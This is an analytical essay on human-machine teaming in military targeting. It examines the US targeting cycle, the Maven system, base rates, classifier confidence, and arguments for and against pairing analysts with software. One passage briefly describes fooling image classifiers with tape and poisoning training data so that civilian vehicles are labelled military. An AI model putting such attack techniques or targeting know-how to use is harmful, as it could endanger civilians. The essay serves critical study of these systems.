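# Human-AI teaming in lethal targeting: giving people and machines the tasks each does well

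## How targets are found and approved, and where software takes part

In human-machine teaming, people and software share a task, and each does part of it or checks the other. In lethal targeting, the task is to establish which objects and people an armed force may attack, and then to attack them. The United States, Israel and Ukraine all use software for parts of this work. Defenders of teaming often argue that people and machines make different mistakes, so a pair should make fewer than either would alone. Judging that argument requires knowing where in the process mistakes can occur and who can catch them.

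Identification matters because of two duties under the law of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. They may not target other civilians or civilian objects such as homes and family cars. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers therefore need to know who is near the target as well as what the target is.

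### One truck, from detection to damage report

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' doctrine on joint targeting, divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff go through these steps quickly when a target has just appeared, and also use them to recheck targets that planners chose earlier. Suppose a covered truck has stopped beside a warehouse some way behind an enemy's front line.

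The first step is to notice a possible target. Analysts can search imagery by eye, but software now does some of the searching. The US military's Maven Smart System, for instance, highlights images for analysts to review (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). If a detection looks worth pursuing, staff may treat it as a potential target, keep watching it, drop it, or enter it on the no-strike list. Failing to recognise a real target, such as a truck carrying rockets, is called a miss. Highlighting reduces the work of searching, but it also means that an analyst may never open an image the software passed over.

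The next step is to classify the truck. Automated target recognition software detects objects in sensor data and classifies them, for example as a tank, truck or civilian car. The software may have added a label before an analyst opens the image, and the analyst then accepts or rejects the label. A false alarm means classifying something as a lawful target when it is not one, such as labeling a bakery's truck as a rocket launcher.

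A correct label may not show whether an object is a lawful target, because an army and a bakery may own the same model of truck. Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that an object or person is a lawful target. US doctrine places it in the fix step, when staff point sensors at the object to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. The means listed in the doctrine include visual recognition, electronic signals and friend-or-foe equipment. Its definition of positive identification doesn't give a percentage for the required certainty.

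Software helps here by linking records about the object and the people around it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an invented case from a group that investigates civilian harm, shows one way this could go wrong. A phone enters a monitored area around a disused community centre that unmarked trucks have been visiting. It sends a text message whose machine translation includes the words "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man. Based on his contacts, posts and movements, it gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for counting someone as a member of the opposing army. The analyst cannot read the dialect and has three minutes, so they skip part of the evidence and confirm the score. Airwars wrote the story as a critic of such systems, and an invented case cannot show how often this happens. It does illustrate a mistake that has little to do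 with recognising shapes, since the software may have located the phone and counted the contacts correctly even if the man is not a fighter.

Once staff have a fix on the truck, they have to keep track of it. If they lose it, under the doctrine they generally return to the fix step and possibly to the start. Software can help by following an object or a signal. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, mention a reported Israeli system that uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. The danger is tracking the wrong target, either because a second truck is mistaken for the first or because someone else now has the phone.

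The review comes in the step the doctrine calls "target", when staff check that an attack would comply with the law of war and the force's rules of engagement, and that the truck is not on a restricted list. They also choose a weapon and estimate collateral damage, the harm to people and property other than the target. Under *JP 3-60*, casualty estimates alone cannot decide the matter, and the most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The doctrine also warns that small changes in circumstances can make estimates of a weapon's effects inaccurate. Software has a smaller recorded role here. Blanchard and Bruun note a suggestion that it could improve damage estimates by mapping critical infrastructure, and mention a US startup that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. A mistake at this step might be to overlook a family sheltering in the warehouse, which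 could make the attack unlawful even if the analyst was right about the truck.

Software then sends the request and supporting data up the chain of command, where a commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves or refuses the attack. The approver's typical mistake is to accept a tidy file based on weak evidence, and the approver may have no independent view of the truck. Approval can be much quicker when an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons finds the target, because doctrine allows a heavily shortened process in which that one aircraft may carry out every step.

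The order then goes to the unit that will fire. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes Maven sending target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved. This means nobody has to retype the details by hand, which is slow and can introduce errors. People still have to watch for changes, and US doctrine requires identification to continue throughout the engagement. If a bus pulls up beside the truck after approval and nobody halts the strike, it could harm the people on the bus even if every earlier step was sound.

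In the last step, assessment, staff confirm that the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. Software can store the results and help analyse them. An error at this stage is easy to overlook because the strike is over. If the report lists the bakery's truck as a destroyed rocket launcher, the records will count the false alarm as a success, and any accuracy figure later calculated from them will be too high.

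### Recognition software, decision support and autonomous weapons

Automated target recognition only finds and labels objects. A decision-support system gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but leaves approval to a person. An autonomous weapon carries out the attack as well. The US Department of Defense adopted a definition in 2012, reported at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), under which such a weapon can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has switched it on. An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence, and some classifications include landmines.

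The same recognition software can be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, but its mistakes have different consequences in each. Suppose it labels the bakery's truck as a launcher. An autonomous weapon will attack the truck unless something prevents it. With a decision-support system, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, harm follows only if a person believes the label and acts on it. The case for teaming relies on having that person between the software's output and the harm. How much protection this gives depends on the person's readiness to doubt the label. Automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, can reduce that readiness.

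Actual equipment is harder to sort into these categories than the definitions suggest. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The same machine can therefore change category when its operator switches modes. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

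People often describe the same differences by the human's place in a loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack on its own while a person watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks without anyone supervising closely enough to intervene. Patriot in manual mode has a human in the loop. In auto-fire mode, the human is on the loop if an operator is watching and can still stop it. The labels describe where approval happens, but not how much checking comes before it.

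They are also less official than they sound. Before the Pentagon revised its autonomy directive in January 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that the directive did not require a human in the loop or use that phrase. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published the next month, says people still routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. This idea has some merit, because a program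 that determines which trucks an analyst sees has already influenced the strike, even if a person makes every later decision.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

How much work human reviewers have to do depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects examined. In an invented example, software examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are real targets, a base rate of 2%. The software recognises 18 of the 20 and misses two. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 vehicles, which makes 49 false alarms. An analyst then has 67 flagged vehicles to review, of which only 18, about 27%, are real targets.

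On a stretch of front where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are real targets, the same software with the same error rates would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 25, so about 95% of its flags would be right. An analyst who learned to trust the software there would trust it far too much after moving to a town.

A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. In the first case the software classified 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have classified 980 correctly. Any claim that a person, a machine or the two together are accurate therefore needs to include at least the false alarms, the misses and the base rate.

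### The Maven Smart System

Maven, the best-known American decision-support system for targeting, grew out of a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. The Army's rapid-deployment XVIII Airborne Corps developed the targeting version through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the first trial in August 2020 did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. By early 2026, every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations worldwide, had licences for it. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all US strikes in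 Iran.

Maven's inputs include satellite and drone imagery, radar and other sensor data, and intelligence reports. Computer-vision software searches the imagery and helps soldiers identify and choose targets. The outputs include highlighted images, a map of friendly forces and targets, and a strike request that moves through the chain of command. That chain decides whether to approve the strike, and Maven passes on fire orders only after a person has approved it. Maven is a decision-support system with automated target recognition inside it and a human in the loop. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

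The best-known claim about Maven, reported by Probasco, is that roughly 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hoped to go on to make a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed.

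This result is striking, but it measures speed and labour rather than accuracy. The commander who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison is between exercises and a real war, and it includes no false-alarm or miss rate for either cell. Accuracy could have improved or worsened. Probasco describes the manual process as full of opportunities for error, and software that removes some of them may well prevent mistakes. But a cell of 20 has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. Soldiers using Maven did notice an algorithm's performance drop as the weather shifted, and they worked with the developers to improve it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

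Evidence from operations is less favorable to Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The timing does not establish that the software caused the increase, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also have changed. But the increase does count against assuming that a faster targeting process is also more accurate.

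## The argument from complementary strengths

Maven's speed does not settle the question of accuracy, which supporters of teaming mostly answer by pointing to how people and machines differ. The best known of these supporters is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) called machine intelligence "brittle". Machines often beat people at narrow tasks, he wrote, but can fail badly outside the conditions their programmers planned for, while people cope better with change and ambiguity. He concluded that the best systems would be "human and machine intelligences working together". In his later briefing slides, *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he wrote, "Humans and machines have different kinds of accidents."

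James Ryseff, an analyst at the research institute RAND, makes a more guarded version of this argument in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024). He argues that a team can outperform either the person or the machine alone if it combines their differences well, but concedes that people's instincts about working with AI often mislead them and that some teams do worse than the algorithm would alone.

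### The six premises

The argument sounds simple, but it depends on at least six claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. **People and machines misidentify different things.** If the software and the analyst both take the bakery's truck for a rocket launcher, having two of them doesn't help.
2. **A combined decision can exploit that difference.** When the two disagree, there has to be some way of settling the matter that favours the one who is right.
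3. **The person notices when the machine is wrong and acts on it.** An analyst who has doubts about a label but approves it anyway prevents nothing.
4. **The work can be arranged so that each part goes to the better party.** This requires knowing who is better at what, under the conditions of the actual operation.
5. **Higher speed and volume do not consume the gain.** If a pair makes half as many mistakes per target but approves three times as many targets, it makes 50% more mistakes in total.
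6. **What is left to the person is still a judgement.** Someone who presses a button because the screen says to has approved the strike without judging it.

Supporters use these premises to defend an accuracy claim and a moral claim. The accuracy claim is that a person and a machine together will produce fewer false alarms and misses than either would alone. The moral claim is that a person should decide whether to kill, and answer for the decision, however accurate the machine is.

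The accuracy claim requires most of the first five premises, though which ones depends on how the person and the machine share the work. It doesn't require the sixth, because an operator who only checks a screen for friendly aircraft may prevent a disaster without weighing anything. The moral claim depends mainly on the sixth premise and would still hold if people and machines made exactly the same mistakes. It also depends on parts of the third and fifth, because the person must be able to refuse and have time to think.

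Scharre's examples show how different the two claims are. In a lecture covered in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he described a little girl he had encountered as a soldier. He believed that a robot following the rules of war would have fired at her. In his view, the robot would have applied the rules correctly but made a moral mistake. In remarks published by CNAS (2016), he also urged United Nations delegates to ask which lethal decisions people should keep even if they had every technology they could imagine. Answering that question would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't show whether human approval reduces the number of bakery trucks that armies destroy.

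### Fitts's list

The idea of giving people and machines the tasks each does best is much older than military AI. In 1951, a group of ten psychologists under Paul Fitts advised a US government board on the future of air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the time:

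| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
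| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers later nicknamed such comparisons MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Scharre's contrast between fast, precise machines and flexible people is a short version of the same list.

Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and the list of human strengths has since shrunk. Pattern perception was a human strength in 1951, but by 2016 Scharre was writing that AI recognised objects in images as well as people or better most of the time. Supporters now mostly leave people the task of understanding context. In Ryseff's example, software may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image without understanding why their commander put them there. Machines may get better at this too, so a sensible division of work could be out of date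 within a few years.

The 1951 report is the classic source for the idea of complementary strengths, yet in it Fitts and colleagues advised against having people watch a machine and catch its occasional mistakes. This is awkward for the teaming argument, because many targeting arrangements give people that job. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors of automatic equipment because long periods of inactivity leave them bored and inattentive, though they presented this partly as a hypothesis for further research. A person who had to take over in an emergency would also need to understand what had been happening just beforehand. They therefore proposed that machines should generally monitor people. Equipment could, for instance, make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

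### Work's "third offset"

In 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made teaming central to Pentagon strategy as part of a third offset strategy. An offset strategy uses technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an opponent's advantages. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) counted battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s as the first and precision-guided weapons, which the Pentagon pursued from the 1970s, as the second. The third would draw on AI and autonomy, and included "human-machine collaboration", in which machines help people make better decisions, and "combat teaming", in which people operate together with unmanned vehicles.

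A month earlier, in a speech covered in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), Work had given one reason for keeping people involved. Automated systems use algorithms based on old data, he said, while a thinking enemy changes strategy all the time. This is a reason to expect people and machines to make different mistakes. An enemy who starts hiding launchers in bakery trucks may fool software trained on last year's launchers. An analyst who has heard about the trick could do better, but may otherwise be fooled too.

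Work said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but he made an exception for defence against attacks at "machine speeds". His example was Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, which does not intercept missiles it calculates will land on empty ground. He was also fairly modest about the evidence, and expected the next budget to include roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test the Pentagon's "hypothesis" about the strategy's components.

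### Scharre's "centaur warfighting"

Scharre named this kind of teaming after the centaur, which is half human and half horse. He set out the case in a 2016 article in a Temple University law journal and in a report from the same year. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) separates three roles that people play in an attack. A person acts as an essential operator by doing something the weapon needs in order to work, such as steering it. They act as a moral agent by judging whether the attack is justified, and as a fail-safe by stopping or changing the attack if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

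One crew performed all three roles over Serbia on 17 April 1999. Two American F-15Es had orders to destroy a mobile radar, and one launched a remotely steered weapon at coordinates from an operations centre. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's sensor became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed an unmistakable Orthodox church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

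This is a strong example of how a final check can help. It is weaker evidence that people and machines make different mistakes, because Scharre's account doesn't trace the bad coordinates to a machine. The officer also had a live picture and direct control of the weapon, which someone approving a strike from a written file does not have.

Scharre thinks machines can increasingly take over the operator's role, often with better results, but that the other two roles will be much harder to automate. His model is the American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, or C-RAM, a radar-directed gun that defends bases. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds automatically. The system also draws a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, which is close to what Fitts and colleagues meant by machines monitoring people. A human operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar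 round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The gun fires only after the operator presses a button.

C-RAM shows that human approval can be compatible with very fast defence. It is less clear how much the approval improves accuracy. Scharre writes that the system could in theory complete engagements safely and lawfully on its own, and he does not say how many wrong shots operators have prevented. Identification is also unusually easy for C-RAM, because a mortar round in flight, unlike a truck, has no civilian lookalike.

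A human operator who fails to prevent an error can still limit the damage, a benefit that per-target accuracy figures would miss. Scharre compares the human in the loop to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, because each engagement needs a new approval and one failure doesn't automatically lead to the next. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though people were in the loop. He blames "unwarranted trust" in the automation, but he also credits the operators with halting the system before it could repeat the mistake many times. This safeguard matters a good deal in air defence, but it would help less in a campaign where each strike is a separate decision and nobody learns for weeks that the target was a civilian truck.

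Scharre himself says that operators need training and a culture of active participation, and that without them a human is in the loop "in name only". He also accepts that some defensive systems must fire without waiting for approval. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), however, in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect AI to direct the people in many future teams.

### Sharing a task and judging the same object

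"Teaming" covers two designs that supporters often treat as one. In the first, the person and the machine do different parts of a task. For example, software searches thousands of images for trucks, and an analyst works out who is using the one it found. In the second, both judge the same object. The software labels the truck a rocket launcher, and the analyst studies the same image to decide whether the label is right.

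Splitting the task makes sense if the person and the machine are each better at their own part. They never both assess the same image, so it doesn't matter whether they would make different mistakes about it, but there is also no second opinion. If the software gives the analyst the wrong truck's movements, the analyst may reason well and still reach a false conclusion.

When an analyst and the software judge the same object, the analyst provides a second opinion. This opinion is useful only if the analyst tends to be right where the software is wrong and forms an independent view before accepting the software's label. Even then, the pair will not always outperform the better of the two.

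Many decision-support systems mix the two designs, and the result protects against false alarms much better than against misses. In the earlier invented example, the software flagged 67 of 1,000 vehicles and missed two real targets. An analyst who reviews the flags could in principle reject all 49 false alarms, but could not recover the two missed targets, because the software alone screened out the other 933 vehicles. An army that wanted to check for misses would need people to review unflagged images too, which would use up some of the labour the software saved.

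The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A trial in which software speeds up searching supports splitting the task, but it doesn't show whether analysts catch the software's wrong labels.

### The chess analogy

Work and Scharre illustrated their case with chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted "advanced" or "centaur" chess, in which a human player consults a program and then chooses the move. In Work's account, two amateurs with three personal computers won a 2005 tournament against grandmasters and machines. Scharre went further in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), writing that hybrid teams were the best in chess and would be "the best in combat as well".

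The 2005 tournament is some evidence that people could add something to the programs of that time. The winners were amateurs, so they are unlikely to have won by understanding chess better than grandmasters. A human partner might instead contribute what Scharre describes in centaur chess, where the player manages the strategy, points the program towards promising lines, and decides what to do when several programs disagree. That would be encouraging for armies, since they could train people in these skills. But one team's win in one tournament doesn't show that teams in general beat the best machines.

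A footnote in Scharre's 2016 report also weakens the analogy. He wrote that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected that as computers improved, this would become true of longer and longer games, until people added no value however much time they had. His source was a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, and the post's title suggested that the turning point might be approaching.

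Chess engines have become much stronger since 2005, so a result from that year can't show that centaurs are the best players now. A person probably adds little or nothing to a leading engine in ordinary play, and may well worsen its play by overruling it, though a human hint may still help in odd positions. Neither Work nor Scharre offers a test with today's engines.

Chess also differs from targeting in ways that could favour the human partner. Chess players see the whole board, and the rules never change. In war, the enemy hides and invents new disguises, so there may be more situations that the software's designers did not anticipate. But while a chess player soon finds out who won, an analyst may never learn that a label was wrong, which makes it much harder to judge when to overrule the software. Chess is therefore a poor guide to how much a person adds to target recognition. It does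 show that the human contribution depends on the time available and the quality of the machine, and that it can fall to zero.

### The objection that automation changes the job

Comparing strengths may be the wrong way to divide the work. Dekker and Woods (2002) argued this in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, drawing on research in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. They wrote that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines", whereas lists like Fitts's treat it as a substitution, in which the machine takes over one part of a job and the rest stays the same.

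An analyst who searches imagery of one road by eye, for example, works slowly but learns what normal traffic looks like there. The analyst can spot an odd truck partly because they have seen thousands of ordinary ones. Once software does the searching, the analyst sees only the vehicles it flags. They gradually lose their sense of what is normal, and they must also guess why the software flagged a particular truck. Measurements of how well the analyst recognised trucks before the software arrived may no longer apply.

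Bainbridge (1983) anticipated the objection in *Ironies of Automation*, arguing that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. The usual approach to automation left operators responsible for abnormal conditions. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reached a similar view in *On Your Watch* by reconstructing the grounding of the ship Royal Majesty from the crew's perspective. They observed that people often introduce automation to reduce errors and workload, but that it also changes the nature of the work.

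If this is right, it weakens the premise that each task can be given to whichever of the two, person or machine, does it better, since which one is better may change as soon as the work is divided. It also casts doubt on whether the person will notice the machine's mistakes, because the skill needed to notice them may have come from doing the work the machine now does.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend Fitts's list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They point out that engineers still have to decide what to automate, and can't do so from advice to make machines good "team players". They add that the 1951 report already contained many of the later criticisms, including a warning that pilots who relied on automatic landing equipment might lose their skill at landing by hand. These points are fair, but de Winter and Dodou defend the list as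 a theory that explains which tasks designers automate, and say explicitly that it is not a guide to engineering decisions. The list can explain those choices well without showing that any particular pair is accurate. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the attempt to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

A better reply is to accept most of the objection and conclude that armies must design and test the division of work as a whole. Ryseff's proposal for detecting roadside bombs shows what this would change. Software learns most easily to find poorly camouflaged bombs, which soldiers already find. He would prefer a model that detects fewer bombs overall if they are ones that soldiers miss. Suppose soldiers find 70 of 100 bombs. A model that finds 60, all of them among those 70, adds nothing. A model that finds only 20, all from the remaining 30, raises the total to 90. A developer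 who tested the models without soldiers would choose the first because it finds more bombs.

The figure of 90 assumes that the soldiers keep searching as carefully as before. Dekker and Woods give good reason to doubt this, because soldiers with a detector may look less closely themselves. The only way to find out is to test soldiers and software together. A targeting test would give the same kind of imagery to analysts alone, to the software alone and to the two together, with a realistic base rate and realistic time limits, and count the false alarms and misses in each case. The testers would then need to repeat it after the analysts had used the software for some months, long enough for their habits to change.

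## How machines and people each misidentify targets

The case for teaming starts from the premise that soldiers and software mostly misidentify different objects. This is plausible because people and software recognise a truck in very different ways. But different methods can still produce the same mistakes, and some things that mislead software also mislead people. A test of soldiers and software together would therefore be most useful if it recorded which objects each got wrong.

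### From an image to a label

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as the part of a satellite image containing a vehicle, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on many images in which people have already labelled the vehicles, rather than writing down what a rocket launcher looks like. They run the images through a network of simple calculations whose settings start out more or less random. After each batch, a training program compares the network's output with the human labels and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. After enough adjustments, the network usually labels new images correctly, provided they resemble the training images.

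In use, the image enters the network as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. The first layers of calculation respond to edges and textures, and later layers to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels. The last layer produces a raw score for each class. The program then typically turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 100%, using a formula called softmax:

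confidence in a class = e^(raw score of that class) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the raw scores for a vehicle are 4 for "rocket launcher", 2 for "cargo truck" and 0 for "car". Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63. Since 54.6 is about 87% of 63, the program reports "rocket launcher" with a confidence of about 87%. Someone has to choose a threshold above which the program flags a vehicle. It would flag this one at a threshold of 80% but not at 90%. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

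The program's confidence scores add up to 100% across the classes on its list, whatever is in the picture. If the vehicle is a lorry carrying drainpipes and the list has no such class, the program still divides the 100% among launcher, truck and car, and may give most of it to "launcher". Developers can add a "none of these" class or a separate check for unfamiliar objects, but these can also fail.

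A classifier's confidence score can differ from its chance of being right. Engineers call a classifier calibrated if about 90% of the objects it scores at 90% really are what the label says. A classifier can be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another. Suppose it is calibrated on a stretch of front where half the vehicles are real targets, so that a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a target. In a town where only 2% are real targets, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for a vehicle with the same score fall to 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%, but the screen still shows 90%.

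### Where recognition software fails

Unfamiliar terrain and weather are the best-documented problem. A 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly in Russia or Germany because the landscape is so different. Maven's developers ran into this problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview about Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe algorithms that were not adapted to snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and got technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. After the retraining, the software began to find objects.

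The episode supports both sides, because the software was brittle but its developers repaired it quickly. The repair depended on someone noticing the problem and on having images of the new conditions, so the first people to use such software in a new place are likely to get its worst results. People also find it harder to recognise vehicles in snow. But an analyst knows it is snowing and can be more cautious, whereas a classifier's confidence may stay high.

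Camouflage hides the features that a classifier relies on, and a decoy imitates them. An inflatable launcher may have the right outline and even the right shadow, and a classifier trained only on ordinary pictures has little else to use. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) argues that computer vision is mature, that the main obstacles are institutional, and that the software should be used much more widely. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Pierson nevertheless accepts that identifying targets requires constantly updated labels as enemies modify their equipment and camouflage, and that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining.

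Some deceptions work only on software. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a demonstration in which researchers put tape on a stop sign and led an image-recognition system to classify it with high confidence as a speed limit sign. A human driver would see a stop sign with tape on it. An enemy could also tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning, so that the classifier consistently labels a certain civilian vehicle as military, for instance. It is less clear how often an enemy could manage either trick against a military classifier it has never examined, or how well tape would work against a satellite camera.

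In other cases the software labels the image correctly, but the information attached to it is wrong. A database may list a building as a barracks years after the army moved out. Press reports attribute the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated intelligence. Recognition software may not catch this kind of error, because the building may look much the same from above.

Targets are hardest to identify when their status depends on context. Pierson points out that recognizing something as a tank is enough for many kinds of analysis, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-designed models. Better training images should help with that. They would help less with an example from *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) by Ramos, an American who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and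 a classifier could label the child correctly every time without determining which. Ramos thinks no amount of data will solve this problem. That seems too strong, since software can also use what happened before and after a single image, but a label and a confidence score are not enough.

### Measured accuracy

Few accuracy figures for military recognition software are public, and most of those are old. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes Maven's first deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help, although more than half its detections were wrong.

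Press reports in 2024 put Maven's success rate in tests at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. The training images were mostly of deserts, and the software did worse in other terrain. These figures are out of date, because developers have had years to retrain the models and computer vision in general has improved.

Recent claims are much more favourable but come without numbers. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page, lists among Maven's achievements improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The agency's director made the same claim in May 2024, the same year as the reports that put Maven well behind human analysts. The claim and the reports could both be right if the tests used different models, objects or terrain, but nobody can check without the error rates.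 MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them within Maven. That is useful, but outsiders can't tell from accreditation alone how many false alarms a model produces.

Results also vary with where the software runs. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on a group of experimental American drones "has not been successful". Algorithms repurposed from Maven sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers, but the military had trouble fitting them to many different drones, and they arrived late. This was at least partly a failure of engineering and organisation, so it doesn't contradict the claim that recognition from satellite images is now good. The best current software probably beats a tired analyst at finding common vehicles in familiar terrain,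 but assuming this for a particular operation without a test would be a mistake.

Accuracy figures, however good, cannot show whether people and software make different mistakes. Suppose the 2024 figures are correct and the software and the analysts judged the same 100 objects, with the software getting 40 wrong and the analysts 16. If all 16 of the analysts' mistakes were among the software's 40, the software was never right where the analysts were wrong. If none were, at least one of them was right about every object. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, they would share about six. The published percentages are consistent with all three possibilities, so only an object-by-object comparison could test whether the mistakes differ.

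During a live American raid in Maven's early days, Kraus reports, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Most of the software's detections were wrong at the time, so the screeners had to put up with many false ones to get this one. The incident suggests that even software much less accurate than people can find things they miss, though it is only one case.

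### Where people fail

People often miss targets because they never look at the imagery that shows them. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. People also miss targets in footage they do watch. Manson told Bateman that before Maven, the military in one case had five people watching drone video all day, and they still missed a lot.

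In laboratory experiments on visual search, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Software with a fixed threshold doesn't have this weakness, because it applies the same standard however often targets appear. But when targets are rare, its false alarms outnumber the real targets. The prevalence effect is therefore one of the better reasons to expect unaided people and software to make different mistakes.

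Fatigue, fear and expectation are harder to study in a laboratory, but Ramos describes them from experience. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from burning ammunition was drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

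Ramos had what looked like three sources in agreement, but they may not have been independent. Snipers who expect the enemy to appear are more likely to take a figure in the smoke for an enemy, and a machine-gun team that has heard the snipers' report is more likely to confirm it. Ramos believes software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still argues that a person should make the decision. A program that compared the aiming point with the known positions of friendly troops could have helped more than a classifier, much as C-RAM draws no-fire zones around friendly aircraft.

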